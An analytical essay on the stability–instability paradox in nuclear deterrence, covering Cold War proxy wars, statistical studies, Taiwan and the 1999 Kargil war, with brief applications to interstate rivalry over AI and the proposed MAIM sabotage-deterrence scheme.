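# The stability–instability paradox and AI rivalry below the superintelligence threshold

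## What the stability–instability paradox says

The stability–instability paradox is the claim, in international relations theory, that the safer two nuclear-armed rivals feel from all-out nuclear war, the freer they feel to fight at lower levels, through border clashes, proxy wars and smaller provocations. Strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s while thinking about the United States and the Soviet Union, and scholars later applied it to India and Pakistan. The reasoning may also apply to rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI), because it requires only a conflict that both sides dread (the top level) and a range of hostile acts that stop short of it (the lower level).

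### Deterrence and the second strike

A state deters an attack when it convinces a rival that the losses from attacking would outweigh the gains. Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to retaliate, which carries little weight if a first strike would destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. Wohlstetter (1958) made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* against the many Western writers of the 1950s who assumed that two nuclear-armed states deterred each other automatically: "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." One journalist had supposed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers could deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance that one of those bombers would survive the attack at about one in a million, even if the Air Force kept them at separate sites in very strong shelters. A surviving bomber would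 still have to receive the order to retaliate, reach Soviet territory with enough fuel, get past the air defenses and destroy its target.

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. When both sides have this capability, each can destroy the other no matter who moves first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. In his 1988 article *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how an all-out nuclear war would differ from earlier wars. Britain and France were worse off after the Second World War than before it, but better off than if the Nazis had won, so fighting made sense for them. After an all-out nuclear war, each side would be worse off than if it had made whatever concession would have avoided the war.

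### Snyder's argument and Jervis's restatement

Mutual assured destruction gives leaders a reason to avoid all-out war. As early as 1954, the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart suggested that the hydrogen bomb, by making full-scale war less likely, raised the odds of limited war "pursued by widespread local aggression". The United States then relied on massive retaliation, the threat to answer even limited aggression with nuclear weapons, but it was hard to believe that Washington would start a nuclear war over a small incursion. Glenn Snyder, the American political scientist whose name later writers attach to the paradox, thought that Soviet leaders probably did not believe it. In his 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense*, he wrote that they would feel there was "a range of minor ventures which they can undertake with impunity", even though there was a real chance of retaliation.

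The passage usually cited for the paradox comes from Snyder's 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. It says that the more stable the "strategic" balance of terror (the nuclear standoff itself), the less stable the overall balance at lower levels of violence. Snyder presented this as a point strategists often made, and immediately added, "but one could argue precisely the opposite." Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, discovered this qualification only when he went back to the original for *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). Snyder did not use the paradox's name, as *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) points out, but by 1988 Jervis was crediting him with a discussion of the "stability-instability paradox."

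Jervis gave the claim its usual form in 1984, in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*. He wrote that the more stable the balance between two nuclear powers is against total war, the less stable it will be "at lower levels of violence." The claim is about degree, so owning nuclear weapons is not enough to produce the paradox. Two rivals whose arsenals could survive a first strike should fight each other more than two rivals whose arsenals could not. Krepon, on Arms Control Wonk, doubts that the nuclear balance was very stable during the Cold War, since Washington and Moscow saw more danger as their nuclear competition sped up. But he agrees that both governments took care to avoid major war and treated the threat of nuclear retaliation as an insurance policy that left them room for proxy wars and provocation.

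"Stable" has a narrow meaning in this argument. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, defines strategic stability as a low likelihood that a conventional war will escalate to the nuclear level. He adds that this likelihood is a matter of decision-makers' perceptions, which can change over time. The paradox therefore concerns the danger leaders think they face, which may differ from the actual danger.

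### Two readings of the mechanism

On one reading, stability at the nuclear level limits how far a small conflict can escalate. Leaders on both sides know that nobody will choose nuclear war, so each side can start a small conflict with a fair idea of the worst that could follow. Strategists modeled this on Cold War Europe. The United States had promised to protect Western Europe with nuclear weapons because most analysts in the 1950s thought the Soviet army was stronger on the ground. Kapur recounts that the promise lost credibility as the Soviet nuclear force grew. Washington might fight a nuclear war for American territory, but it was unlikely to risk the destruction of its own cities to save France or Germany. A Soviet government that reasoned this way could invade and expect to win without setting off a nuclear war.

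The other reading follows Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote much of the early theory of deterrence. He argued that a nuclear war could start without either side wanting or choosing it, because governments can lose control of a crisis. A government that knowingly enters a crisis takes that risk and imposes it on its rival, which Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". If he was right, fear of nuclear war also restrains small conflicts.

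Jervis sided with Schelling. He reported the claim that nuclear weapons may make violence at lower levels easier, but answered that sharp confrontations can get out of control, so states will start them only when they have extremely strong reasons. A long conventional war leaves time to negotiate before the damage becomes unbearable, whereas a nuclear war could devastate both sides within days or hours. His example of events escaping control is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union through a navigational error and said, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." Jervis also cites a historical study by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who found that governments almost never challenged a deterrent threat unless they first believed that they could calculate and control the risks. This supports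 his argument, since doubt about control seems to discourage states from such challenges. It also suggests how the paradox can still occur, because leaders need only believe that they can control the risks.

*Explaining Limited Conflicts* takes up an old complaint that Schelling never specified how things would get out of control. In some of the crisis models that followed his work, an impersonal player called "Nature" makes the fatal move, and the two governments only raise or lower what the modelers call the "autonomous risk of war". Kennedy's stray plane is an example of the kind of accident Schelling had in mind, but it doesn't explain how likely such accidents are. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* ties the risk to the forces that governments choose to deploy. In its model, two states dispute an asset, and neither would deliberately launch a nuclear strike to keep the other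 from getting it. They may still fight a conventional war over it, which could turn nuclear. Those forces affect both who would win the conventional war and how great the nuclear risk is.

### The decision rule

A single rule can express both readings. A state commits a hostile act if

*g* − *c* > *p* × *D*

where *g* is what the state gains from the act, *c* is the direct cost, *p* is the chance that the act leads to escalation to the top level, and *D* is the loss if that happens. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

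Let *g* be 10 and *c* be 2, so the act is worth 8 before counting the risk of escalation. If nuclear war would mean a loss *D* of 200 and its probability *p* is 0.05, the expected loss is 10 and the state holds back. Now suppose both sides build secure second-strike forces, so that nuclear war would ruin both countries and *D* rises to 1,000. The paradox arises if leaders conclude that nobody will choose such a war and *p* falls to 0.005, because the expected loss is then only 5 and the state acts. In the case Schelling and Jervis describe, accidents and misjudgments remain possible and *p* falls only to 0.02. The expected loss is then 20, and the state has more reason to hold back than it had before the stalemate.

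The dispute is therefore about how far *p* falls. The state breaks even when *p* equals (*g* − *c*) / *D*, which is 0.04 before the stalemate and 0.008 after it. Because the stakes rise fivefold, *p* has to fall from 0.05 to below 0.008, a drop of more than a factor of six, before the state becomes bolder. It does not have to reach zero, which fits Snyder's 1961 remark that Soviet leaders could feel free to try minor ventures despite some real chance of retaliation, provided the chance was small enough.

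The rule treats doing nothing as harmless, but Jervis notes that a state can rationally start a war it expects to lose if it thinks the consequences of not fighting would be worse. Suppose that holding back would leave the state worse off by 3. In the first case above, the act is then worth 11 compared with doing nothing, against an expected loss of 10, so the state goes ahead. The rule also treats *p* as fixed, though governments work hard to change it. The United States responded to the problem in Europe by deliberately raising *p*. According to Kapur, Washington stationed ground troops on the continent largely as a trip wire, and it placed short-range nuclear weapons there so that any Soviet attack would automatically involve American nuclear forces. In effect, American strategists were calling for a less stable nuclear balance, though Kroenig and Trager note that the strategists avoided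 the word "destabilize" and talked about "coupling" a conventional war to a nuclear one.

### Where the chance of escalation comes from

In a working draft, Kroenig and Trager built a formal model in which the chance of escalation follows from what each side expects the other to do. Two states dispute a good, and State 1 holds a share *q* of it. Either state may start a conventional war. State 1 would win the whole good with probability *w* at a cost of *c*₁, so it prefers war to the existing division when *w* − *c*₁ is greater than *q*. Once war begins, both states decide simultaneously whether to launch nuclear weapons.

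Suppose that State 1 could destroy most of State 2's arsenal by striking first. In a conventional war, it would be tempted to do so. State 2 knows this, and although it would much rather avoid nuclear war, it would also rather launch its weapons than lose them on the ground. State 1 knows that too, which gives it another reason to strike. Both conclude that any conventional war between them would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. In this model, peace depends on the weapons being vulnerable. If both arsenals could survive a first strike, neither state would be tempted to strike first, a conventional war would stay conventional, and a state that was unhappy enough with its share would fight.

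The model has a second solution, in which each side expects the other to answer any challenge with nuclear weapons, so neither ever challenges. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear powers have fought many small conflicts. That is a sensible choice, but it means their conclusion rests partly on the historical record and not only on the mathematics. A bigger limitation is that nuclear war in this model always results from a decision. The model shows that the cap reading is coherent, but not whether the cap holds when wars can start by accident.

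Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that their result can reverse if nuclear war comes by chance and the chance grows as the conventional fighting gets worse. A less stable nuclear balance can then produce more conventional conflict, because the stronger side, afraid of escalation, does not press its advantage, and the weaker side sees an opening. In terms of the decision rule, the danger of nuclear war lowers *c* for the attacker because it restrains the defender. Kroenig and Trager expect this to be the exception. Kapur argues that it describes India and Pakistan, including the Kargil war of 1999, and he complains that scholars who invoke the paradox there do not agree on what it is. Some attribute the violence to the fear of escalation, others to its absence. Making a nuclear balance safer should help if the danger causes small wars, but it will bring more of them if the lack of danger does.

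Kroenig and Trager also tested the paradox against data on pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992. They counted a pair as stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Moving from an unstable to a stable balance was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a militarized dispute, or about ten and a half times the original probability. They report that the result survives controls for other causes and is not explained by states building such forces because they expected trouble. The paradox predicts an effect in this direction, but its size should be treated with caution because the sample had only 46 disputes, which included threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Their standard for stability is also much weaker than the second-strike capability Wohlstetter described, since a missile that can reach Moscow may still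 be destroyed before launch. We also cannot infer from this correlation what leaders were thinking when they started a dispute, which is where the two readings differ.

### Questions for the AI cases

The proposed counterpart in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 scheme in which rivals would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. No state is known to have adopted it, so any effect on lesser hostilities has to be inferred. The nuclear debate suggests four questions to ask about each case. The first is whether the hostile acts began before the top-level threat. If they did, the threat cannot have started them, though it might still make them worse. The second is what restrains them. Fear of escalation counts under *p* × *D*, while lost trade and criminal charges count under *c*. The third is whether they change who wins at the top level. A proxy war in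 a distant country left both nuclear arsenals much as they were, but a stolen AI model could move the thief closer to dominance, which gives the victim a stronger reason to escalate. The fourth is whether the victim can tell them from a top-level attack. An intruder who enters a laboratory's network to copy a model may look much like one who has come to wreck it, so the victim may respond to a theft as though it were sabotage.

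## Proxy and limited wars of the Cold War

Between 1945 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in wars on several continents, but their armies never openly fought each other. Many of these were proxy wars, in which a power armed or trained a local combatant and left the fighting to it. The stability–instability paradox seems to explain both why there were so many and why the two governments took such care to contain them, but only for the period after a nuclear stalemate began. Hiim and Tunsjø, in *The Geography of a U.S.-China War*, date the Soviet second-strike capability to the early 1960s, about a decade after the Korean War began.

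### Korea

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950 with Stalin's approval. An American-led United Nations force pushed the invaders back and advanced toward the Chinese border, and that autumn China sent in several hundred thousand troops. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb ten months before the invasion. It had a handful of nuclear weapons, while the United States had roughly 300, and Soviet bombers could not reach most American cities and return. China had no nuclear weapons.

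Stalin had no secure second-strike capability when he accepted North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950, so such a capability cannot have emboldened him. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller assumed that Stalin would have accepted the attack at least as readily in a world without nuclear weapons, since he had accepted it despite a vast American lead in them.

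Both sides in the Korean War fought under limits. American aircraft did not bomb enemy fighter bases across the Yalu River in Manchuria, and President Truman refused to blockade the Chinese coast or use atomic weapons. The Chinese and North Koreans did not attack American bases in Japan. Stalin sent fighter pilots, but they flew planes with Chinese or North Korean markings and had orders to stay away from the front, where they might be captured if shot down. American officials learned that the pilots were Soviet but kept it secret, since publicity would have brought demands for retaliation against the Soviet Union.

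Nuclear fear explains little of this. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 1951 that fighting China would be "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time". He wanted American forces available for Europe, which the Soviet army could threaten with or without an atomic bomb. Mueller makes the same point about officials, who repeatedly justified restraint by citing the danger of war with the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower believed that his nuclear threat had brought the Chinese to serious armistice talks in 1953. But Mueller cites a reassessment by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who found that Washington had communicated the threat poorly and that Stalin's death that year mattered more.

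Mueller thinks the Korean War discouraged the Soviet Union from further open probes, because the United States had rushed to defend a country it had previously called peripheral. "There have been no Koreas since Korea," he writes. If he is right, the Soviet Union gave up such probes during the 1950s and did not resume them after acquiring a second-strike capability, which is hard to reconcile with the paradox. His claim needs some qualification, however, because North Vietnam sent Soviet-supplied tanks across the border into South Vietnam in 1972.

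### Vietnam and Afghanistan

The timing of the Vietnam War suits the paradox better. The United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to fight communist insurgents and the North Vietnamese army, and by then both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. The Soviet Union supplied the North with aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles, and Soviet crews operated some of the first missile batteries. China rotated more than 300,000 engineers and anti-aircraft troops through the North over several years, but neither China nor the Soviet Union sent infantry to fight the Americans.

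The United States never invaded North Vietnam, and President Johnson kept most bombing away from the Chinese border. He remembered that in 1950 an advance toward China's border had brought China into the Korean War. China had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964 but could not deliver one to the United States, so Johnson feared its army rather than its nuclear weapons. He also feared war with the Soviet Union, and in that case nuclear and conventional fears are hard to separate.

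Johnson may have overestimated the risk. In May 1972 his successor, Richard Nixon, mined the harbor at Haiphong, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies for the North. Moscow protested but still hosted him at a summit two weeks later. In the decision rule's terms, Johnson had acted on a higher *p* than Nixon turned out to face. The episode suggests that a superpower could do more at the lower level than its leaders had assumed. But Nixon was willing to test the limit in good part because relations with both Moscow and Beijing were improving, and the nuclear balance was only part of that.

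In Afghanistan the roles were reversed. Soviet troops entered in December 1979 to save a communist government, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) armed the guerrillas who fought them, sending the weapons through Pakistan. For several years the CIA bought mostly Soviet designs, many from China and Egypt, so that a captured rifle would not reveal who had paid for it. In 1986 it began to supply Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, which were recognizably American. The United States sent no combat troops. Soviet and Afghan government aircraft struck targets in Pakistan, but the Soviet army did not invade, even though the guerrillas kept their camps and supplies there. Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, reportedly told his intelligence chief that "the water in Afghanistan must boil at the right temperature", meaning that the guerrillas should hurt the Soviets without provoking a major attack on Pakistan.

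The invasion is weak evidence for the paradox. Mueller compares it with the American escalation in Vietnam and the Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, all efforts to hold on to a friendly regime. Moscow did not yet have a reliable second strike when it crushed the Hungarian uprising. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* also notes that the Soviet Union showed little restraint when it repressed revolutionary movements within its sphere of influence.

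American aid to the guerrillas fits the theory better. The United States helped them kill thousands of Soviet soldiers over nine years and sent better weapons as the war went on, which suggests that American leaders did not expect the Soviet Union to attack the United States in response. But they could have reached that judgment without a nuclear stalemate. Stalin armed the forces fighting the Americans in Korea, and Soviet pilots fought alongside them, when the United States held nearly all the world's atomic weapons.

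### The Sino-Soviet border in 1969

In 1969, soldiers of two nuclear-armed states, China and the Soviet Union, fought each other directly. On March 2, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a small disputed island in the Ussuri River, called Zhenbao in Chinese and Damansky in Russian, and killed about thirty of them. In a larger battle on March 15, the Soviet side used tanks and rocket artillery. The two sides clashed again on the Central Asian border in August.

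The fighting stayed close to the border, but the Soviet Union made nuclear threats. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders were worried enough to leave Beijing that October, and the two governments opened border talks the same month. Fear of nuclear attack seems to have affected what the Chinese government did. Moscow's fear of war, however, had little to do with Chinese warheads. Mueller cites the Soviet historian Roy Medvedev, who wrote that Moscow was afraid of war with a "poorly armed but extremely populous and fanatical China".

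The 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict runs against the paradox because China, the weaker side, fired first. China had only a small arsenal, and none of its missiles could reach Moscow. In Kroenig and Trager's model, two states with such an unequal nuclear balance should avoid even conventional war. Mao Zedong seems to have wanted to warn off the Soviet Union, which had invaded Czechoslovakia seven months earlier. A state that feels threatened may take a risk that the theory predicts it will avoid, much as the decision rule gives a different result when holding back would be very harmful. One case cannot refute a claim about probabilities, but this one shows that nuclear powers may fight a small war without feeling safe from a large one.

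### How the rivals kept wars small

Governments reached most of these limits without negotiating them. Schelling called this tacit bargaining and argued that the limits most likely to hold are those both sides can recognize without discussion, such as a river or a complete ban on a type of weapon. "No atomic weapons" is a clearer limit than "only a few small ones", which each side could interpret differently. The Yalu was one such limit in Korea.

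States also have a military reason to accept limits. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, summarize a model by the political scientist Robert Powell in which a challenger decides how much conventional force to use against a nuclear-armed defender. More force improves the challenger's chances if the war stays limited, but also makes the war more likely to escalate. In the Korean War, the American generals who wanted to bomb Manchuria were thinking of the military advantage, while Truman was concerned about escalation.

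Secrecy also helped keep these wars limited. Truman could ignore Soviet pilots in Korea without looking weak as long as Moscow denied they were there and Washington did not contradict the denial. The CIA's later purchases of Soviet-made rifles gave Moscow a similar excuse to ignore the American role in Afghanistan. These limits still left room for a great deal of hostility, including spying that both sides expected and Western controls on trade with the Soviet bloc.

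The superpowers put some rules in writing after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, American officials had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which at first carried only teletype messages. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet government that the aircraft leaving American carriers were going to help the ship. Without the message, Moscow might have taken them for the start of an American intervention.

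China and the Soviet Union had a direct telephone line, but when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to call the Chinese leaders in March 1969, the operator in Beijing refused to connect him.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for American and Soviet warships that followed and harassed one another. In 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, had collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement forbade ships to simulate attacks on each other, required ships shadowing a formation to keep clear of it, and established yearly meetings where naval officers could review complaints. Representatives of the two navies signed it during Nixon's Moscow summit with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, a little over two weeks after the United States mined Haiphong.

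These agreements matter to the dispute about accidents. If Schelling and Jervis were right that the risk of losing control restrains small conflicts, then a hotline that lowers that risk should also weaken the restraint. Soviet-backed interventions in Angola in 1975 and Ethiopia in 1977 did follow the agreements, but they also followed the American defeat in Vietnam, which made Washington less likely to respond with troops and is probably the better explanation. The agreements also did not lead either bloc to rely on the other's good behavior. According to *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, both spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional assault, and no state in the Cold War expected its opponents to hold back.

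### Mueller's case against nuclear explanations

Mueller argues more broadly that the superpowers would probably have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons. Crediting the bomb with that peace assumes that there would otherwise have been a war, and he sees little reason to think so. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who had lived through it wanted another. The only two states able to start a third world war had won the second and were fairly content with what they had. Soviet ideology favored subversion and revolution over Hitler's kind of conquest.

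The West mainly feared that the Soviet Union would seize Western Europe, and Mueller thinks American industry would have deterred that by itself. During the Second World War the United States had sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks while supplying its own forces on two fronts. Stalin was impressed, and he had no way to stop the Americans from mobilizing again and wearing him down. Mueller compares conventional and nuclear war to jumping from the fifth floor and the fiftieth. The second is more terrifying, but nobody who finds life even minimally satisfying is likely to do either.

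Many strategists disagreed with Mueller. Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz attributed the near-zero probability of war between the superpowers to their military deployments together with "the fear of escalation to general nuclear war". Jervis's point that neither side could gain from an all-out nuclear war also counts against Mueller's view.

Mueller's own history can also be used against his argument. He explains that the governments that started the two world wars thought they could avoid a long war of attrition, and that some early success with short campaigns encouraged Germany and Japan. A leader can therefore remember the horrors of the last war and still believe that the next one will be quick. That belief is much harder to hold about a war with a rival whose missiles would survive the opening attack. Mueller half concedes the point when he lists extreme circumstances in which nuclear weapons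 might help prevent war, including a major power's desperate fear that it is about to lose an arms race catastrophically. He regards this as insurance against an unlikely calamity, but supporters of the bomb's importance could reply that this is the role they claim for it.

The paradox still holds under his argument, but it depends on leaders believing that a conflict will escalate to something intolerable, and much less on what that something is. He argues that the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan happened because leaders did not hold that belief. In the decision rule, this means that restraint depends mostly on *p* once *D* is very large. If so, the same reasoning could apply to a top-level conflict without nuclear weapons, as long as both sides dread it enough.

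### Statistical tests

Historians can disagree about any single war. Bailo and Goldsmith criticize the literature for concentrating on two pairs of states, the American–Soviet and the Indian–Pakistani, that were probably chosen because they seem to confirm the theory. Statistical studies avoid this selection problem by looking at every pair of states in every year. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both members of a pair have nuclear weapons. He also found evidence that such pairs take more risks in lower-intensity disputes, and took the two findings together as support for the paradox. Pairs with only one nuclear state were more likely to have disputes and more likely to go to war.

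Bell and Miller (2013) reproduced Rauchhaus's results from his own data and code and found a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) reports that earlier work had found two nuclear states to be some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. The historical record is too small to establish an effect that large. Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010 cover 44 pairs of nuclear states, with 1,115 yearly observations. Even if none of those years had contained a war, the data would be compatible with a true rate of about one war every 370 years for a given pair.

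Using a method they considered more appropriate, Bell and Miller found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. The weapons could still have a modest effect, which would be hard to detect because wars between any two states are rare. Bell and Miller point out that nuclear powers have other reasons not to fight each other, including the cost of a conventional war between great powers and the distance between most of them. They also found little evidence for the other half of the paradox. Once they controlled for how much nuclear pairs had fought before acquiring the weapons, those pairs did not fight more often at low levels.

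Bell and Miller agree with Rauchhaus that pairs of countries in which only one has nuclear weapons are more prone to low-level conflict, but not that they are more prone to war. They attribute the low-level conflict to new nuclear states widening their interests and quarreling with countries they had not fought before. They reject the idea that such states use the bomb as a shield against stronger opponents.

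Controlling for earlier conflict is sensible for many pairs of states, but it is less informative for the most important pair, the United States and the Soviet Union. They had been serious rivals for only about four years when the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear bomb, so there is hardly any pre-nuclear record to compare with the rest of the Cold War. Bailo and Goldsmith raise a different objection, which applies to both studies. Most pairs of states have no reason to fight, so a test that compares the superpowers with a pair like Tanzania and Turkey will make nuclear rivals look unusually violent, whether or not nuclear weapons are the cause. Their averages, on a scale of conflict intensity that reaches 7 in these data, illustrate the problem.

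| Pair, 1954–2010 | Yearly observations | Average conflict level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 | 5.92 |
| United States–China | 47 | 1.09 | 4.50 |
| United States–Soviet Union/Russia | 57 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| United States–Pakistan | 21 | 0.93 | 2.67 |
| Soviet Union/Russia–China | 47 | 0.80 | 4.50 |
| All 44 pairs with two nuclear states | 1,115 | 0.25 | 5.92 |
| All 1,627 pairs with one nuclear state | 51,484 | 0.04 | 7.00 |
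| All 13,813 pairs with no nuclear state | 513,622 | 0.01 | 7.00 |

The nuclear pairs average about 25 times as much conflict as the non-nuclear ones, but 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs, including allies such as Britain and France, had none. A few long-standing rivalries account for much of the difference, so Bailo and Goldsmith studied three pairs separately: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. They compared each with a "synthetic" pair, a weighted blend of other pairs, to estimate how much conflict there would have been without nuclear weapons. Conflict rose substantially above that estimate, as generally expected, in only one of the three.

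These results do not necessarily contradict Kroenig and Trager's finding in favor of the paradox. Rauchhaus and his critics compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not, whereas Kroenig and Trager compare nuclear pairs with one another, which is a closer test of a claim about degrees of stability.

Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, found that opponents of nuclear states showed restraint in using violence during international crises from 1945 to 2000, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Deterrence theory predicts the restraint. The small effect on crisis frequency supports the paradox less, although the study covers non-nuclear opponents as well as nuclear ones.

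*Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) is the most relevant recent study for the Cold War. Atwell and Logan think earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight through others, as with Soviet missiles in North Vietnam and American Stingers in Afghanistan. When they added an indicator for indirect conflict to the data, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. This is the strongest statistical support for a link between nuclear weapons and proxy war, but the cause is uncertain because the states that own nuclear weapons are mostly the ones with the money and reach to arm foreign clients anyway.

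### Taiwan and the nuclear stalemate with China

During the Cold War, the nuclear stalemate was in theory most dangerous in Europe, but the wars happened elsewhere. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025) explain this by geography in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*. Central Europe was a compact land theater full of cities and military targets, and leaders on both sides recognized that a war there would be extremely hard to keep limited. Research from the early 1980s suggested that the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) would have needed hundreds of battlefield nuclear weapons to stop a significant part of the Soviet Union's 20,000 tanks, and that this would have killed a million people or more. On this account, a stable nuclear balance makes limited wars easier only where they can be kept limited.

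Hiim and Tunsjø conclude that a limited war in maritime East Asia is more likely than a land war was in Cold War Europe. China and the United States could both expect to confine a war to Taiwan and the surrounding sea and air. The United States has no trip-wire force on the island and has given it no ironclad guarantee. Losing Taiwan would be bad for Washington but would not threaten the country's existence. Chinese leaders might therefore persuade themselves that the Americans would stay out or fight cautiously. Hiim and Tunsjø think limited nuclear use is also more likely than it was in Europe, because a nuclear weapon could hit an aircraft carrier or an isolated base without destroying a city. They still think the threshold for nuclear use is very high.

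Korea offers some evidence that such limits can hold. Hiim and Tunsjø say the United States would have to decide whether to strike the Chinese mainland, and China whether to strike American bases in Japan. Both sides faced similar choices in the 1950s and held back. But China could do little damage to Japan then, and its missiles can now reach the American bases there. The prediction is also untested, since there has been no war over Taiwan, and the difficulty of landing an army on the island may deter Beijing whatever it believes about escalation. Hiim and Tunsjø recommend arming Taiwan with weapons such as anti-ship missiles, because they doubt that Chinese leaders would find American nuclear threats credible in a limited war.

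Hiim and Tunsjø's analysis of Taiwan also has implications for rivalry over AI. The United States and China already have a nuclear stalemate, and they expect fear of nuclear annihilation to restrain both governments. If American planners would not "trade New York for Taipei", they would not risk New York over a stolen AI model, and officials in Beijing can infer this. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, a podcast episode on Atwell and Logan's article, discusses how nuclear risk affects covert action and cyber operations, and what this means for competition between the two countries. The stalemate may therefore already encourage them to hack each other's AI laboratories or sabotage each other's projects.

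That makes it harder to blame such behavior on a threat like MAIM. Governments that steal AI secrets today do so under a nuclear stalemate that is decades older than the technology, and without any declared threat to attack a rival's AI project. A new threat could make them bolder only by removing some danger that still holds them back. If the nuclear balance has already removed most of that danger, a new threat could remove only what remains, while the risk of sabotage would be an additional one for both sides.

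## India and Pakistan from Kargil to May 2025

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since they became independent in 1947. India would accept the Line of Control, the de facto border through the territory, as permanent. Pakistan wants more of Kashmir but has the weaker military, whereas the suspected aggressor in Cold War Europe had the stronger army. Kapur uses this difference to explain why nuclear danger would encourage small wars in South Asia.

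### The Kargil War of 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February, their prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore and promised to work to prevent both nuclear and conventional conflict. That winter and spring, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops left empty in winter. Pakistan said the intruders were militants, but most were soldiers of its Northern Light Infantry. The intruders took a strip 8 to 12 kilometers deep along a 150-kilometer front, overlooking a road that supplied Indian forces in the north of Kashmir.

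India discovered the intrusion in May and raised its force in the area from fewer than 10 infantry battalions to more than 50 by late July. The troops had to attack uphill, generally above 15,000 feet, under artillery and machine-gun fire. In 1965 India had answered a Pakistani attack on Kashmir by invading Pakistan farther south. This time Vajpayee's government forbade its soldiers and pilots to cross the Line of Control, although an attack elsewhere would have let India fight on easier ground. Kapur attributes this restraint at least partly to fear of a Pakistani nuclear response. Holding back also won India sympathy abroad, which would have been a reason for restraint even without nuclear weapons.

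By early July India had retaken several important peaks. Sharif flew to Washington and agreed on July 4 to withdraw, and President Clinton promised to take a "personal interest" in efforts to resolve the Kashmir dispute. The fighting ended later that month. More than 1,000 soldiers had died. India put its own dead at 527, and estimates of Pakistani losses range from about 400 to several thousand.

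The Kargil war contradicted some prominent optimists. Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* quotes the political scientist Devin Hagerty, who wrote in 1998 that international relations had no more "ironclad" law than that nuclear states do not fight wars with one another.

### Why Pakistan took the risk

One explanation, which applies the paradox directly, is that Pakistan could seize a few peaks because neither government would let such a dispute end in nuclear war. Kenneth Waltz, whom Kapur quotes, argued that "the impossibility of fighting at high levels" makes fighting at low levels possible. An Indian government review of the war also found that the 1998 nuclear tests had left room for conflict below a certain threshold, and that Pakistan had exploited that room.

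Kapur's objection starts from the military balance. In the early 2000s India had about 1.2 million active-duty personnel to Pakistan's 550,000, and roughly twice as many combat aircraft. Pakistan might have held its own for the first few weeks of a war, because India spreads its forces widely in peacetime, but within months India could have massed enough troops to win. If nuclear war had been unthinkable, India could have answered Kargil with such a campaign. Pakistan therefore needed India to believe that a large war might turn nuclear. Fear of nuclear war would also bring in outside powers, who might press for a better Kashmir settlement than Pakistan could get by itself.

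Pakistani officials described this reasoning to Kapur in interviews. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister when Pakistan was becoming able to assemble a bomb in the late 1980s, recalled that army officers were sure India "could not resort to conventional war" over Kashmir. Pakistan then began to arm and train insurgents there on a large scale. It sent in its own troops only after the open nuclear tests of 1998. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said the possibility of a conventional conflict getting "out of hand" had deterred India and given other countries a stake in peace.

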